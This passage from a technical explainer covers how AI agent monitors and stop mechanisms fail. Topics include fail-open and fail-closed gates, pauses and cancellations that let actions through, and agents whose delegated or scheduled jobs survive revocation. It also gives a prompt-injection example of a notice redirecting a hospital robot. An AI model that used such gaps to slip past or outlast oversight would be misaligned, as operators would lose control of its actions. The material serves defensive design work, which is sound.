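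Another option is to keep the "violated" verdict permanent but limit it to one task, which the operator then deliberately ends. This makes sense if a single attempt is reason enough to distrust everything else the agent does in that task.

If the software records a timeout as a violation, and the monitor of attempted actions never leaves the violation state, a half-second fault will block the agent for the rest of the session. A monitor error should hold or block only the request that the monitor failed to judge.

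### What blocking costs

Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD with five language models on DTap, a benchmark of simulated applications with both harmless tasks and attacks. LEANGUARD stopped every call whose effects it couldn't determine. It stopped 5,792 calls for this reason, including 2,323 from harmless tasks. Nearly half of the stopped calls, 2,728, were general shell commands, which can do almost anything. Another 835 were orders to trade shares at the market price, where the amount of money isn't known in advance.

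The agents' success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. That would be a terrible price for failing closed, but most of the loss has another cause. Sankar and colleagues had given the agents permission to read records but not to change them. They examined the 1,918 harmless runs in which an agent succeeded without the guard and failed with it, and classified each by LEANGUARD's first intervention:

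| First intervention | Runs |
|---|---|
| It refused to register a patient in the medical application | 992 |
| It refused a change for which the agent had no permission or approval | 810 |
| It couldn't determine the effect of a call | 67 |
| It met another error, such as a missing resource | 36 |
| None, so the runs differed by chance | 13 |

Only 103 runs, about 5%, first encountered a fail-closed check. In telecommunications, where harmless tasks rarely require changes, the success rate was 75.1% without the guard and 75.3% with it.

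The 5% may be too low for an agent that has permission to make changes, because an agent that LEANGUARD stopped for lack of permission might otherwise have run into a fail-closed check later. The share differs greatly between applications. In finance, 60 of the 149 lost runs began with a call whose effect LEANGUARD couldn't determine.

In simulated customer service tests, LEANGUARD blocked 1,702 calls. A fault in its own adapter, which mishandled the precision of prices, caused 72 of these blocks. A fail-open gate would have let those 72 calls through unchecked.

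A fault in a monitor that many systems share can stop all of them at once. This happened on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a new configuration file for its sensor, which watches Windows computers for signs of an attack. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause report of August 2024, the file called for a comparison with a 21st input value, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The sensor crashed when it tried to read the missing value from memory it wasn't allowed to access. Because the sensor ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

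The mismatch had existed for months without causing a crash because earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many couldn't restart properly until somebody repaired them by hand, and airlines, hospitals and banks had to interrupt their work.

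The sensor was so deeply connected to the computer that its crash stopped Windows, though nobody had decided that a sensor failure should do so. Similarly, for a company with a hundred agents behind one fail-closed monitor, *B* in the calculation above grows with the number of agents that stop together. One remedy is to release changes to the monitor to a few agents first. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after the failure for files like the one that caused the crash.

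### Holding the action and trying again

Many monitor failures are short, so a retry often avoids both the harm of allowing an unchecked action and the work lost by blocking a safe one. If each attempt to reach the monitor independently fails 2% of the time, three attempts will all fail for one request in 125,000. But if the monitor is down for ten minutes, three attempts within a second will all fail. The gate therefore needs longer pauses between attempts and a rule for what to do when the retries run out, since a gate that then lets the action through still fails open.

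Retrying can also make a language-model monitor less safe. Suppose the model responds to an unsafe request with a readable denial 50% of the time, an unreadable refusal 45% of the time and "allow" 5% of the time. A gate that blocks after an unreadable reply lets this request through 5% of the time. A gate that repeats the question until it gets a readable reply lets it through in 5 of 55 cases, or about 9%. Dropped connections are a better reason to retry, since they usually have nothing to do with the request's content.

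In *AGM*, Gao, Ni and colleagues (2026) use holding and retrying for a robot arm that moves a given number of cubes. The robot has to keep count, because the scene can look the same after the second cube as after the fourth. After each grasp or release, the system checks whether the step succeeded before recording progress. The robot and the checking software run on separate machines, so the connection between them can fail. If it does, the system receives a marker that means "no verdict", never a made-up verdict. It then leaves its record of progress unchanged and tries again after a pause.

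Gao and colleagues also discarded every real-robot run in which such a fault occurred. That is good practice in an experiment, because the reported success rates then measure how well the robot does with working checks, but they leave out how well it does when a check fails. Those failures matter in deployment, because a company can't discard a run in which its agent has deleted a real database.

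After two or three rejections in a row, depending on the kind of step, the robot moves on as though the step had succeeded. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this avoids a standstill but risks recording progress that hasn't happened. That risk may be acceptable for a robot counting cubes, but if the same rule applied to a monitor that approves deletions, an agent could delete anything by repeating its request enough times.

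Unlike a check, which can usually be repeated without harm, an action may be unsafe to repeat. If the gate lets a deletion through and the connection breaks before the result comes back, the database may or may not have been deleted. LEANGUARD then keeps its reservation and does not retry the action automatically, because a retry could delete a database that somebody had just restored.

The agent may also retry on its own. After LEANGUARD denied a call, Sankar and colleagues compared a message saying only that the call had not run with one that named the failed rule and gave a hint. Agents repeated the same call and got the same denial after 30% of the bare messages and 22% of the detailed ones. The message should tell the agent whether the monitor failed or denied the call, because retrying later is the right response to a monitor error but is usually pointless after a denial.

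### A simpler check

When the main monitor is down, a fixed rule could let the agent continue with work that is clearly harmless. For the database agent, the rule might allow a short list of tools that can only read or copy, and block everything else. A list of forbidden commands would be a weaker fallback, because the agent can write a script that deletes a database without using any of them. The rule also must not depend on whatever made the main monitor fail, so it can't rely on looking up tickets if the ticket system is down.

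The experiments with the cube-moving robot, all in simulation, give some idea of how much a simpler check can preserve. The full system tracks points in the camera image to see whether a cube rises with the gripper. In one variant, Gao and colleagues replaced this with a test of whether the gripper was holding something and had moved upwards, and kept the check on placements. In another, they removed both checks. These are the shares of runs in which the robot completed its task:

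| Task | Full checks | Simpler grasp check | No checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the same cube on a target several times | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Put several cubes in a bin | 84% | 78% | 82% |

In the first task, the simpler check preserved almost all of the benefit. In the second, even removing the checks made little difference. Each figure comes from 50 runs, or from two sets of 50 for the full system, so a gap of four percentage points is two runs. Gao and colleagues explain that a cube released over the bin almost always falls in, so there is little for a check to catch.

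These checks protect a count rather than a database, and the percentages don't carry over to agents, though the pattern probably does. The value of a fallback check depends on how often the actions it covers would go wrong without it. A company can estimate that rate from its own logs before the monitor fails.

### Asking a person

A person can sometimes find evidence that the monitor couldn't, for example by calling the manager who is supposed to have approved the deletion. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) builds this into a gate for robots that a language model directs. An operator signs a structured mission that lists the permitted actions, objects and places. If a field of a proposed action is missing or ambiguous, the system must reject the action or ask for clarification rather than guess. A second, independent gate checks physical safety, and the robot acts only if both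 gates accept.

In one example, a hospital robot has to take medicine to Station 101. On the way, its camera captures a notice saying that the station is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The notice may be true, but it can't change the signed mission. The robot can stop, ask the operator, or continue under a newly signed mission.

Chepuri and Srivastava ran 240 attack trials with two language models. The models went along with the attack in 109 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. Chepuri and Srivastava call these results preliminary. Every trial contained an attack, so the results don't measure how often such a gate would interrupt an operator during ordinary work.

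That number matters most when the monitor is down, because every request then goes to a person. If 100 agents each make two requests a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to judge one, the company needs 100 people. With fewer, either the requests pile up or people approve them without reading. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even though each session contained just one. It makes sense to combine the policies and send people only the few requests where a mistake would be serious. The gate could use the simple rule to allow copies. For a deletion, it could retry the monitor for a minute, then ask a person, and block the deletion if nobody answers.

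Blocking is a safe last resort for a deletion, because the database stays as it was, but it isn't safe for every action. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robotics, points out that stopping at once can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Blocking a database agent can be similarly risky if the gate stops the second half of a migration after the first half has gone through.

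## When is stopping the agent itself safe?

Engineers who build dangerous machines have long had to deal with stops that come at a bad moment. Where they can, they use fail-safe design, which means choosing in advance the state a machine should end up in when something fails and building it to reach that state without help.

In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the power fails, or a safety system cuts it, the rods drop under their own weight and end the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still gives off heat, so the cooling must keep working. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

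An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight, so designers install spare systems that take over when one fails. Some of its components can still be stopped safely. MCAS on the 737 MAX, for example, can switch itself off because pilots can fly without it.

Whether an agent can stop safely depends on its task. An agent that copies old files to an archive can stop at almost any moment. An agent that adjusts the number of servers behind a booking site needs a fallback, such as a fixed rule that keeps plenty of servers running, because traffic may rise after the agent stops.

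### Permission that runs out

A stop command works only if it reaches the agent. A fail-safe agent doesn't need a stop command, because it may act only while it has a recent signal that it has permission and that its monitor is healthy. If the monitor crashes, the network fails or an operator withdraws permission, the signals end and the agent has to stop.

Suppose the monitor sends a signal every two seconds, and each signal permits the agent to act for seven seconds. If the monitor crashes, the agent's permission ends within seven seconds. If the network independently loses 1% of the signals, permission runs out by accident only when three in a row are lost, which happens about once every 23 days. If each signal gave permission for only three seconds, a single loss would stop the agent, and this would happen about 430 times a day.

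The seven seconds must run from when the monitor sends the signal, not from when it arrives. The gate also has to check the permission immediately before each call, because an expired permission doesn't stop a request that has already been sent. For long operations, the provider would have to check the permission again before making the change final.

If the agent's own software enforces the time limit, a bug there can defeat it. A company can instead use access tokens that expire quickly unless someone renews them, so that the cloud provider rejects the agent once its token expires. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, note that this limits how long an agent can keep its authority after its controller is lost. But the agent may already have used its token to create another token, or to start a job that never checks the token again.

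### What a stopped agent leaves behind

Ending the agent's process doesn't guarantee a safe state, because work it started elsewhere may continue and whatever it was changing may be unusable.

Suppose the database agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database while the booking system stays in use. If it copies each record and immediately removes the original, a stop halfway leaves the booking system unable to find 5,000 customers. A better plan is to copy all the records, bring the copy up to date, switch the booking system over and leave the old database for somebody to delete later. Most interruptions are then harmless:

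| When the stop comes | What it leaves | Safe to leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway through copying | A complete old database and half a copy | Yes |
| Just before the switch | A complete old database and a copy that slowly goes out of date | Yes |
| During the switch | Some booking servers writing to the old database and some to the new one | No |
| After the switch | A complete new database and an old one that nobody uses | Yes |

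With this plan, the unsafe period lasts only as long as the switch, perhaps a few seconds instead of hours. A stop that arrives during the switch can wait until the switch is complete. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, has a similar rule. The system first brings its current action to a defined safe intermediate state, then asks a qualified person to take over. The exception has to be an action that is itself dangerous, such as an unapproved deletion, which should be stopped before it finishes.

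The agent may also have handed work to other machines. In an example from Zhu and Wang, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The operator then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees that its process has ended, but a worker on another machine can still pick up the message and carry out the reservation. The database agent could cause the same problem by scheduling a deletion for midnight.

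A message may be travelling between two machines whose queues are both empty, so checking each machine in turn isn't enough. Zhu and Wang's protocol first stops anyone from issuing new permissions under the old authorisation. Each service then blocks actions that depend on that authorisation, and a coordinator matches every message sent with one received. The result is "quiescent" if everything matches, "not quiescent" if some work is still live, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing, and a timeout never counts as "quiescent".

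In their tests, a scheduled action still went through when the operator only cancelled the task, and also when the operator withdrew the authorisation without setting up barriers. The action failed when barriers were in place. The tests did not involve a real cloud provider, and if a service offers no way to query or block its pending work, the result will be indeterminate.

Stopping an agent can trigger a new task. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent, which requires a record that the task exists. If the records are incomplete, the operator may have to stop unrelated work as well.

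### Five ways to stop an agent

An operator has several options short of ending the process. The speeds here are rough:

| Form of stopping | Speed | How to reverse it | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one call | Immediate | Allow the call later | An agent that may try another way |
| Pause | Usually after the current step | Resume | Valid credentials, locked data and calls already under way |
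| Revoke access | Seconds to hours, depending on how long services accept old permissions | Issue new credentials | Half-finished work and jobs that services have already accepted |
| Undo and abort | Minutes to hours | Do the work again | Effects that nothing can undo, such as an email that someone has read |
| Terminate | About a second for the process | Restart, without anything the agent hadn't saved | Everything outside the process |

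The table orders the ways of stopping an agent from mildest to most final, not by speed. Terminating the process is quick, but it may be the wrong first step because the agent's memory may contain the only list of what it changed. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires termination to produce a record of the final state. Revoking access too early can also prevent the changes from being undone, if the program that undoes them uses the agent's credentials. A sensible sequence is to pause the agent, save its records, revoke its access, let a separate program with its own credentials undo the changes, and then end the process.

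This assumes that a pause stops the agent from acting. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks with small programs that contained no language model. Five of the frameworks can ask for a person's approval before an action. In all five, when an agent made two calls in the same step and only one needed approval, the other went ahead while the run was waiting for a person. Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as a request for approval took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 actions scheduled for later did.

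Cancellation was no more reliable. In all six frameworks, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled, usually because the tool ran in a separate thread that the framework couldn't interrupt.

The approval problem is more common with some models than others. In ten tasks written for the study, GPT-4o put a call that needed approval in the same step as another call in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. The other call was a harmless lookup, so these figures don't measure how often the problem causes damage. In more natural customer service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds every action during a pause and rejects it after a cancellation. The gate added about a millisecond per change and, like Ferrando's, works only if every action passes through it.

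Agents that delegate to other agents are harder to stop. *Airlock* (2026) reports that A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, lets an operator cancel only one task at a time and doesn't guarantee that a cancellation succeeds.

### Undoing what the agent did

Planning researchers call an action reversible if later actions can restore the initial state (*POLAR*, 2026). Many useful actions are not reversible. Cancelling a flight frees the seat, but the airline may keep a fee. Software engineers therefore often settle for *compensation*, an action that makes up for an earlier one as well as possible. In the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987, a long task consists of small steps, each paired with a compensating step. If the task fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

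*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that choose their steps as they go. RAC records every tool call in a log outside the agent. When a call fails, RAC tries again if the problem seems temporary, then looks for another tool that can do the same job. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log and compensates for each completed call. Developers can specify which call compensates for which, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Otherwise, a language model has to guess.

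They compared RAC with a plain LangGraph agent, the same agent with instructions on how to recover, and SagaLLM, in which a language model plans the whole task and its compensating steps in advance. These are the successes out of three runs on tasks whose descriptions didn't mention the failures:

| Task | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
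| Machines fail permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The last of three bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the other two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Keeping the log outside the agent seems to help, but three runs is a small sample. When Perera and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with the stronger GPT-5.4, all four systems failed the booking task in every run. The researchers also had to repair SagaLLM's published code, which may have put SagaLLM at a disadvantage.

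Undoing an agent's actions can itself go wrong. In one test without limits, SagaLLM kept making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions. If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool changed nothing. So if an agent deleted a database that had no backup, RAC could finish its rollback with the data still gone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has a safer rule, which classifies actions in advance by whether they can be compensated and requires explicit permission for those that can't.

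Holding back an agent's changes leaves less to undo if the agent is stopped. *Cordon* (2026) makes reversible changes in a shadow copy and keeps outgoing actions, such as emails, in an outbox. It checks the whole task before releasing anything, so stopping the agent before then only requires discarding the copy and the outbox. This method doesn't work for a task that needs an answer from outside before it can continue.

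Rollback is still rare in research on agents that run for long periods. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found a rollback mechanism in only 27. None measured whether a system could undo the effects of its tools after its authority had lapsed, as happens when an operator revokes an agent's access.

### Switching to a simple controller in time

Undoing an agent's work takes time, so the monitor has to act early enough to allow for that. Suppose the booking system must be back in service at 4:00 and undoing the migration takes 40 minutes. The undo script must start by 3:20. If the agent's next step takes 15 minutes and can't be interrupted, the monitor has to decide by 3:05 whether to let that step start, before anything has gone wrong.

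Control engineers call this approach runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches from one to the other.

Let *R* be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. The monitor allows the complex controller's next action only if every state that could result is in *R*. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. If the system starts in *R*, it stays there. The monitor's check ensures this for the complex controller's actions. The simple controller's actions also keep the system in *R*, because if it can keep the system safe from the current state on, it can also do so from the next state.

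The Simplex proof is the same kind as Ferrando's for gates, except that it doesn't assume that doing nothing is safe. It instead requires a simple controller that works and a monitor that has the correct current state. If a sensor fault gives the monitor the wrong state, the guarantee no longer holds.

*R* is hard to write down for a walking robot, so researchers train a model to estimate it. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) reports that a humanoid stopped successfully 96.4% of the time in conditions outside its training. The estimator wrongly approved 3.89% of unsafe stops. When the robot can't stop safely, it switches to a controlled fall. The system doesn't consider finishing a movement first, though that might sometimes be all the robot needs to do before it can stop, just as the agent needs to finish the switch between databases.

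### Training the monitor and the recovery together

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, bring this idea to language-model agents. They define a margin *ℓ(s)* that measures how far a state *s* is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. The value of the agent's current situation *z* is

*V(z) = max*π* min*t* ℓ(s*t*)*

Here π is a way of choosing actions from now on, and *t* runs over all future steps. For each π, the formula measures how close the run would come to failure at its worst point, and *V* is the best value any π can achieve. If *V(z)* is negative, failure is already unavoidable.

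One of the test environments is a shopping site where the agent must get a cart under budget before checkout. Suppose the budget is $50, the cart holds ten items at $9 each, and the agent can remove one item per step. With five steps left, it can bring the total down to $45. With four left, it can only reach $54, so it can no longer meet the budget even though checkout is still four steps away. A monitor that only checks whether the next action causes a failure would detect this too late.

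ReGuard is a small language model that learns by trial and error in a simulator. It estimates how far from failure the agent would stay if it took a given action and then did its best to stay safe. ReGuard uses these estimates both as a monitor, stepping in when the value is negative, and as a recovery policy, picking the action with the highest value.

In a simple driving simulation described in text, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, reached it in 39.5%. A version of ReGuard given the exact positions of the car and obstacles reached it in 85.2%. On the shopping site, ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts.

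Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor based on Llama Guard that could only stop the car. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when the car stopped. A real car at high speed would have kept moving towards the obstacle. Adding a separately trained recovery policy hardly helped, because the monitor raised the alarm too late for the car to recover.

ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its recovery policy failed. It also needs a simulator that shows which actions lead to harm, and few companies have one for their databases.

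### A permanent halt and a full mug

Some safety systems don't let an agent recover from a violation. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) gives each robot task a contract that lists conditions for continuing and for aborting. If the robot breaks the contract, it halts at once and the monitor rejects every later action, so the language model that plans the robot's movements can't override the halt.

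But halting could be unsafe if the robot is carrying a mug of hot coffee. It should set the mug down first, and the monitor would now reject that action too. Obi and colleagues' main results are about which commands the robot accepts. Their system accepted none of 100 unsafe commands and 92.8% of the safe ones. They tested halting only in robot experiments, for which they published no figures, so the results don't show whether halting is safe in a case like this.

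Even a quick, smooth stop can cause a spill. In one test in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026), a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds. The software didn't account for the liquid, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled.

*ARC-2* summarises the three kinds of stop in the machine safety standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 keeps the power on after a controlled stop. A gripper that needs power to hold on would drop the mug after a category 0 or category 1 stop, unless the robot had set it down first.

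Developers can also train a robot to hold on to an object when a safety system takes over. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) measured how far the object moved after the takeover. With the original model, it moved 28.7 centimetres on average. After retraining, when the takeover came midway, the object moved 4.8 centimetres in one set of tasks and 3.2 in another. The first figure also includes earlier takeovers, so the figures aren't fully comparable.

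A contract could keep its permanent halt and still allow a short list of actions for reaching a safe state, such as setting down an object. For the database agent, the list might contain one script that completes the switch and another that reverses it. The agent shouldn't be able to change either script.

### The Cruise accident

A recovery action can do harm if the system has misjudged the situation. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then began to move again.

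In the recall report it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in November 2023, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore tried to pull over out of traffic, with the woman underneath it, instead of staying where it was. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour before its final stop, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' suspension order.

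Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another. In the Cruise case, the car had already stopped, and pulling over made it move again. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. A permanent halt would have been better for the pedestrian, but it is the wrong response for a robot with a full mug.

A system therefore needs to check that a fallback's assumptions hold before using it. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), the fallback brings a robot to an upright stance regardless of its surroundings, so a separate monitor has to determine whether the fallback is safe to use. Similarly, a script that returns the booking system to the old database must first check that the old database is still complete.

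### The legal duty to allow a safe halt

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that their overseers can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act classifies systems used in hiring or as safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but probably not a car rental firm's database agent.

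The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed it in a law that entered into force on July 27, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

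The Act doesn't define a safe state. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the Act also leaves open when someone may stop a system and who is responsible if nobody acts in time. The paper examines 40 legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

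Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop agents, whereas for economic and informational harms they mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority. Incident collections tend to leave out systems that somebody stopped before they did harm, so the 80% probably overstates how rarely people step in.

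## Can a monitor that cannot tell a violation from its own fault safely trigger shutdown?

Suppose the database agent asks to delete "orders" and the monitor finds no approval. Either nobody approved the deletion or the record was lost, and the monitor can't tell which. Stopping the agent may still be right, because the difference between the two causes matters only if they would call for different responses.

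Under Ferrando's condition, a monitor has enough evidence to answer a question if all runs that look the same to it have the same correct answer. The run without an approval and the run with a lost record look the same to the monitor, but the agent broke the rule only in the first, so the monitor can't determine whether there was a violation. Stopping the agent may still be correct in both runs, in which case the same observations are enough to trigger a shutdown.

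An agent that copies old files to an archive is an easy case, because the company loses only an hour of copying if the alarm is false. An agent that is halfway through switching a booking system from one database to another is harder, because stopping it causes an outage. That outage may be worth it if the agent is unsafe, but it serves no purpose if the monitor is at fault.

| Situation | What the shutdown trigger should do |
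|---|---|
| Stopping is safe and cheap | Stop the agent on any alarm or monitor error, and look for the cause afterwards |
| Stopping is dangerous or expensive, and there is time to investigate | Hold the suspicious action, find the cause, then decide |
| Stopping is dangerous or expensive, and there is no time | Choose a milder response, such as blocking one call and letting the agent reach a safe state |
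| The monitor has a silent fault | Stop the agent when the signal that the monitor is healthy fails to arrive |

Sometimes a monitor can only deliver a milder response. *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, describes a monitor that can block a conversation if it can link later requests to that conversation. Otherwise, it can alert the developer but not stop the conversation. Requests through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface get neither response. The response depends on how the developer connects to the model rather than on how much harm the agent could do, so a company with a dangerous agent should find out which response it will get.

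### How many alarms are real

Whether a stop is "cheap" depends on the harm it might prevent and on how often the alarms are right. Suppose an agent breaks its rule in 0.1% of its steps and the monitor detects 95% of these violations. In 1% of the remaining steps, a fault in the monitor or its inputs causes a false alarm. Over 100,000 steps, this gives:

| Kind of step | Steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
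| Violation | 100 | 95 |
| No violation | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 8.7%, are real. The monitor raises a false alarm on just 1% of harmless steps, but there are 999 harmless steps for every violation, so false alarms outnumber real ones.

Let *C* be the cost of a stop and *H* the harm that a stop prevents when the alarm is real. Stopping on every alarm pays if

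*0.087 × H > C*

which means that *H* must be more than about 11.5 times *C*. Losing "orders", at 1,000 hours of work against one hour for a stop, easily meets this condition. An unwanted copy that takes six minutes to remove doesn't.

Suppose the monitor checks itself before it raises an alarm, for example by looking up the approval in a second copy of the ticket records. If this removes 90% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, 95 real and about 100 false alarms remain. About 49% of alarms are then real, and stopping the agent is worthwhile if *H* is more than about twice *C*.

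For harms between 2 and 11.5 times the cost of a stop, automatic stops are worthwhile only with the self-check. For greater harms, stopping on every alarm is worthwhile even without the self-check, which then only saves the company about 900 unnecessary stops.

### What the calculation assumes

These numbers are an illustration, and they rest on several assumptions:

- The company knows the three rates, and they are the same for every step.
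- Every alarm leads to exactly one stop.
- A stop costs the same whether the alarm was real or false. If the company counts only the cost of spurious stops, the factor falls from 11.5 to 10.5.
- A stop after a real alarm comes in time and prevents the whole harm. If it prevents only half, the factor doubles to 23.
- Stopping does no harm beyond *C*.
- Monitor faults cause all the false alarms and don't lower the detection rate.
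- The self-check takes no time, costs nothing and never discards a real alarm.

The second assumption is probably the least realistic. A broken connection causes false alarms at consecutive steps rather than random ones. If each fault lasts 100 steps and raises an alarm at every one, the 999 false alarms come from about ten faults. A company that stops the agent at the first alarm and repairs the connection before restarting would make about ten unnecessary stops, not 999. If the violations don't also come in bursts, about 90% of its stops would be justified. A company should therefore count stops and their causes, because counting alarms can make the trigger look much worse than it is.

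The assumption about the self-check matters most when the harm is great. Suppose the check also discards 10% of the real alarms. Over 100,000 steps, it then avoids about 909 stops but lets through 9.5 more violations, so it is worth using only if *H* is less than about 96 times *C*. Deleting "orders" does harm equal to 1,000 times *C*, so in that case the company would do better to accept all the spurious stops.

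The self-check also has to read a separate record, because the same ticket system would be missing the same approval.

### Time to find the cause

Finding the cause before stopping the agent is possible only if

*t*detect* + t*diagnose* + t*stop* < t*harm

Here *t*harm is the time from the start of the violation until it is too late to prevent the harm. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. If a monitor needed two seconds to detect such a deletion and one second to stop it, six seconds would remain for diagnosis, which is enough time to query a second copy of the ticket records but not to call a manager.

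A gate relaxes the condition because it holds the deletion before it starts. The company can take an hour to find out whether anyone approved it, and the only harm is the delay. But the gate holds only that action, so if the agent has already started something harmful elsewhere, the company still has limited time to prevent that harm.

The times in the condition have to be the longest plausible ones, not the averages. If a diagnosis usually takes two seconds but takes 20 for one alarm in ten, the harm will happen in a tenth of the real violations. The diagnosis therefore needs a deadline that leaves just enough time to stop the agent. If there is no result by then, the trigger should stop the agent anyway or, if stopping is dangerous, start bringing it to a safe state. The deadline still applies if a person makes the decision. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that human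 intervention gives little protection if the operator lacks the information, time or authority to act.

Some harm builds up gradually, so that every minute of diagnosis makes it worse. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *h* the harm per minute if it is, and *d* the length of the diagnosis in minutes. If the diagnosis always finds the right cause, waiting for it pays when

*p × h × d < (1 − p) × C*

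The left side is the expected harm during the diagnosis, and the right side is the expected saving from not stopping a safe agent. Suppose an alarm indicates that an agent may be sending 1,000 customer records a minute to an outside address, and each leaked record will create one minute of work for the company. With *p* at 8.7% and an hour of work lost per stop, diagnosing first is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 38 seconds. If it would take longer, the company should stop the agent first, even though the alarm is probably false.

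### One second in Tempe

Uber once gave its test cars a fixed time for diagnosis. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber was concerned that its automated driving system would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist. When the system recognised an emergency, it therefore suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The human operator had a chance to take over during that second, but the system didn't alert her when it began.

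| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification kept changing between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The system recognised an imminent collision and began to suppress braking |
| 0.2 | The suppression ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
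| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour |

Whenever the classification changed, the system ignored the woman's earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, it took 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds to detect the danger. The suppression took another second, leaving 0.2 seconds to stop.

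Removing the suppression alone wouldn't have prevented the collision. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet away when the system recognised the emergency. At the hardest braking the system allowed, the car would have needed about 87 feet to stop, even if the brakes had reached full force immediately. Braking could still have reduced the speed of the impact, but Uber had designed the system to brake hard only if this would avoid a collision.

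The NTSB accepted that a system under development will raise false alarms and that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable. But the suppression, together with the decision not to brake hard to make an impact milder, reduced the layers of protection. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggest that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

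That left the operator as the main protection, but her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road and the system, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight contributed.

After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression in stages, then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 before, so false alarms might still have increased at the old speed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, newer software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

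If a system needs time to check an alarm, the length of the check should depend on how much time is left to act. Uber's system could also have alerted the operator at the start of its one-second check and begun to slow the car while it was checking. A gentle slowdown does little harm if the alarm is false.

### When no alarm arrives

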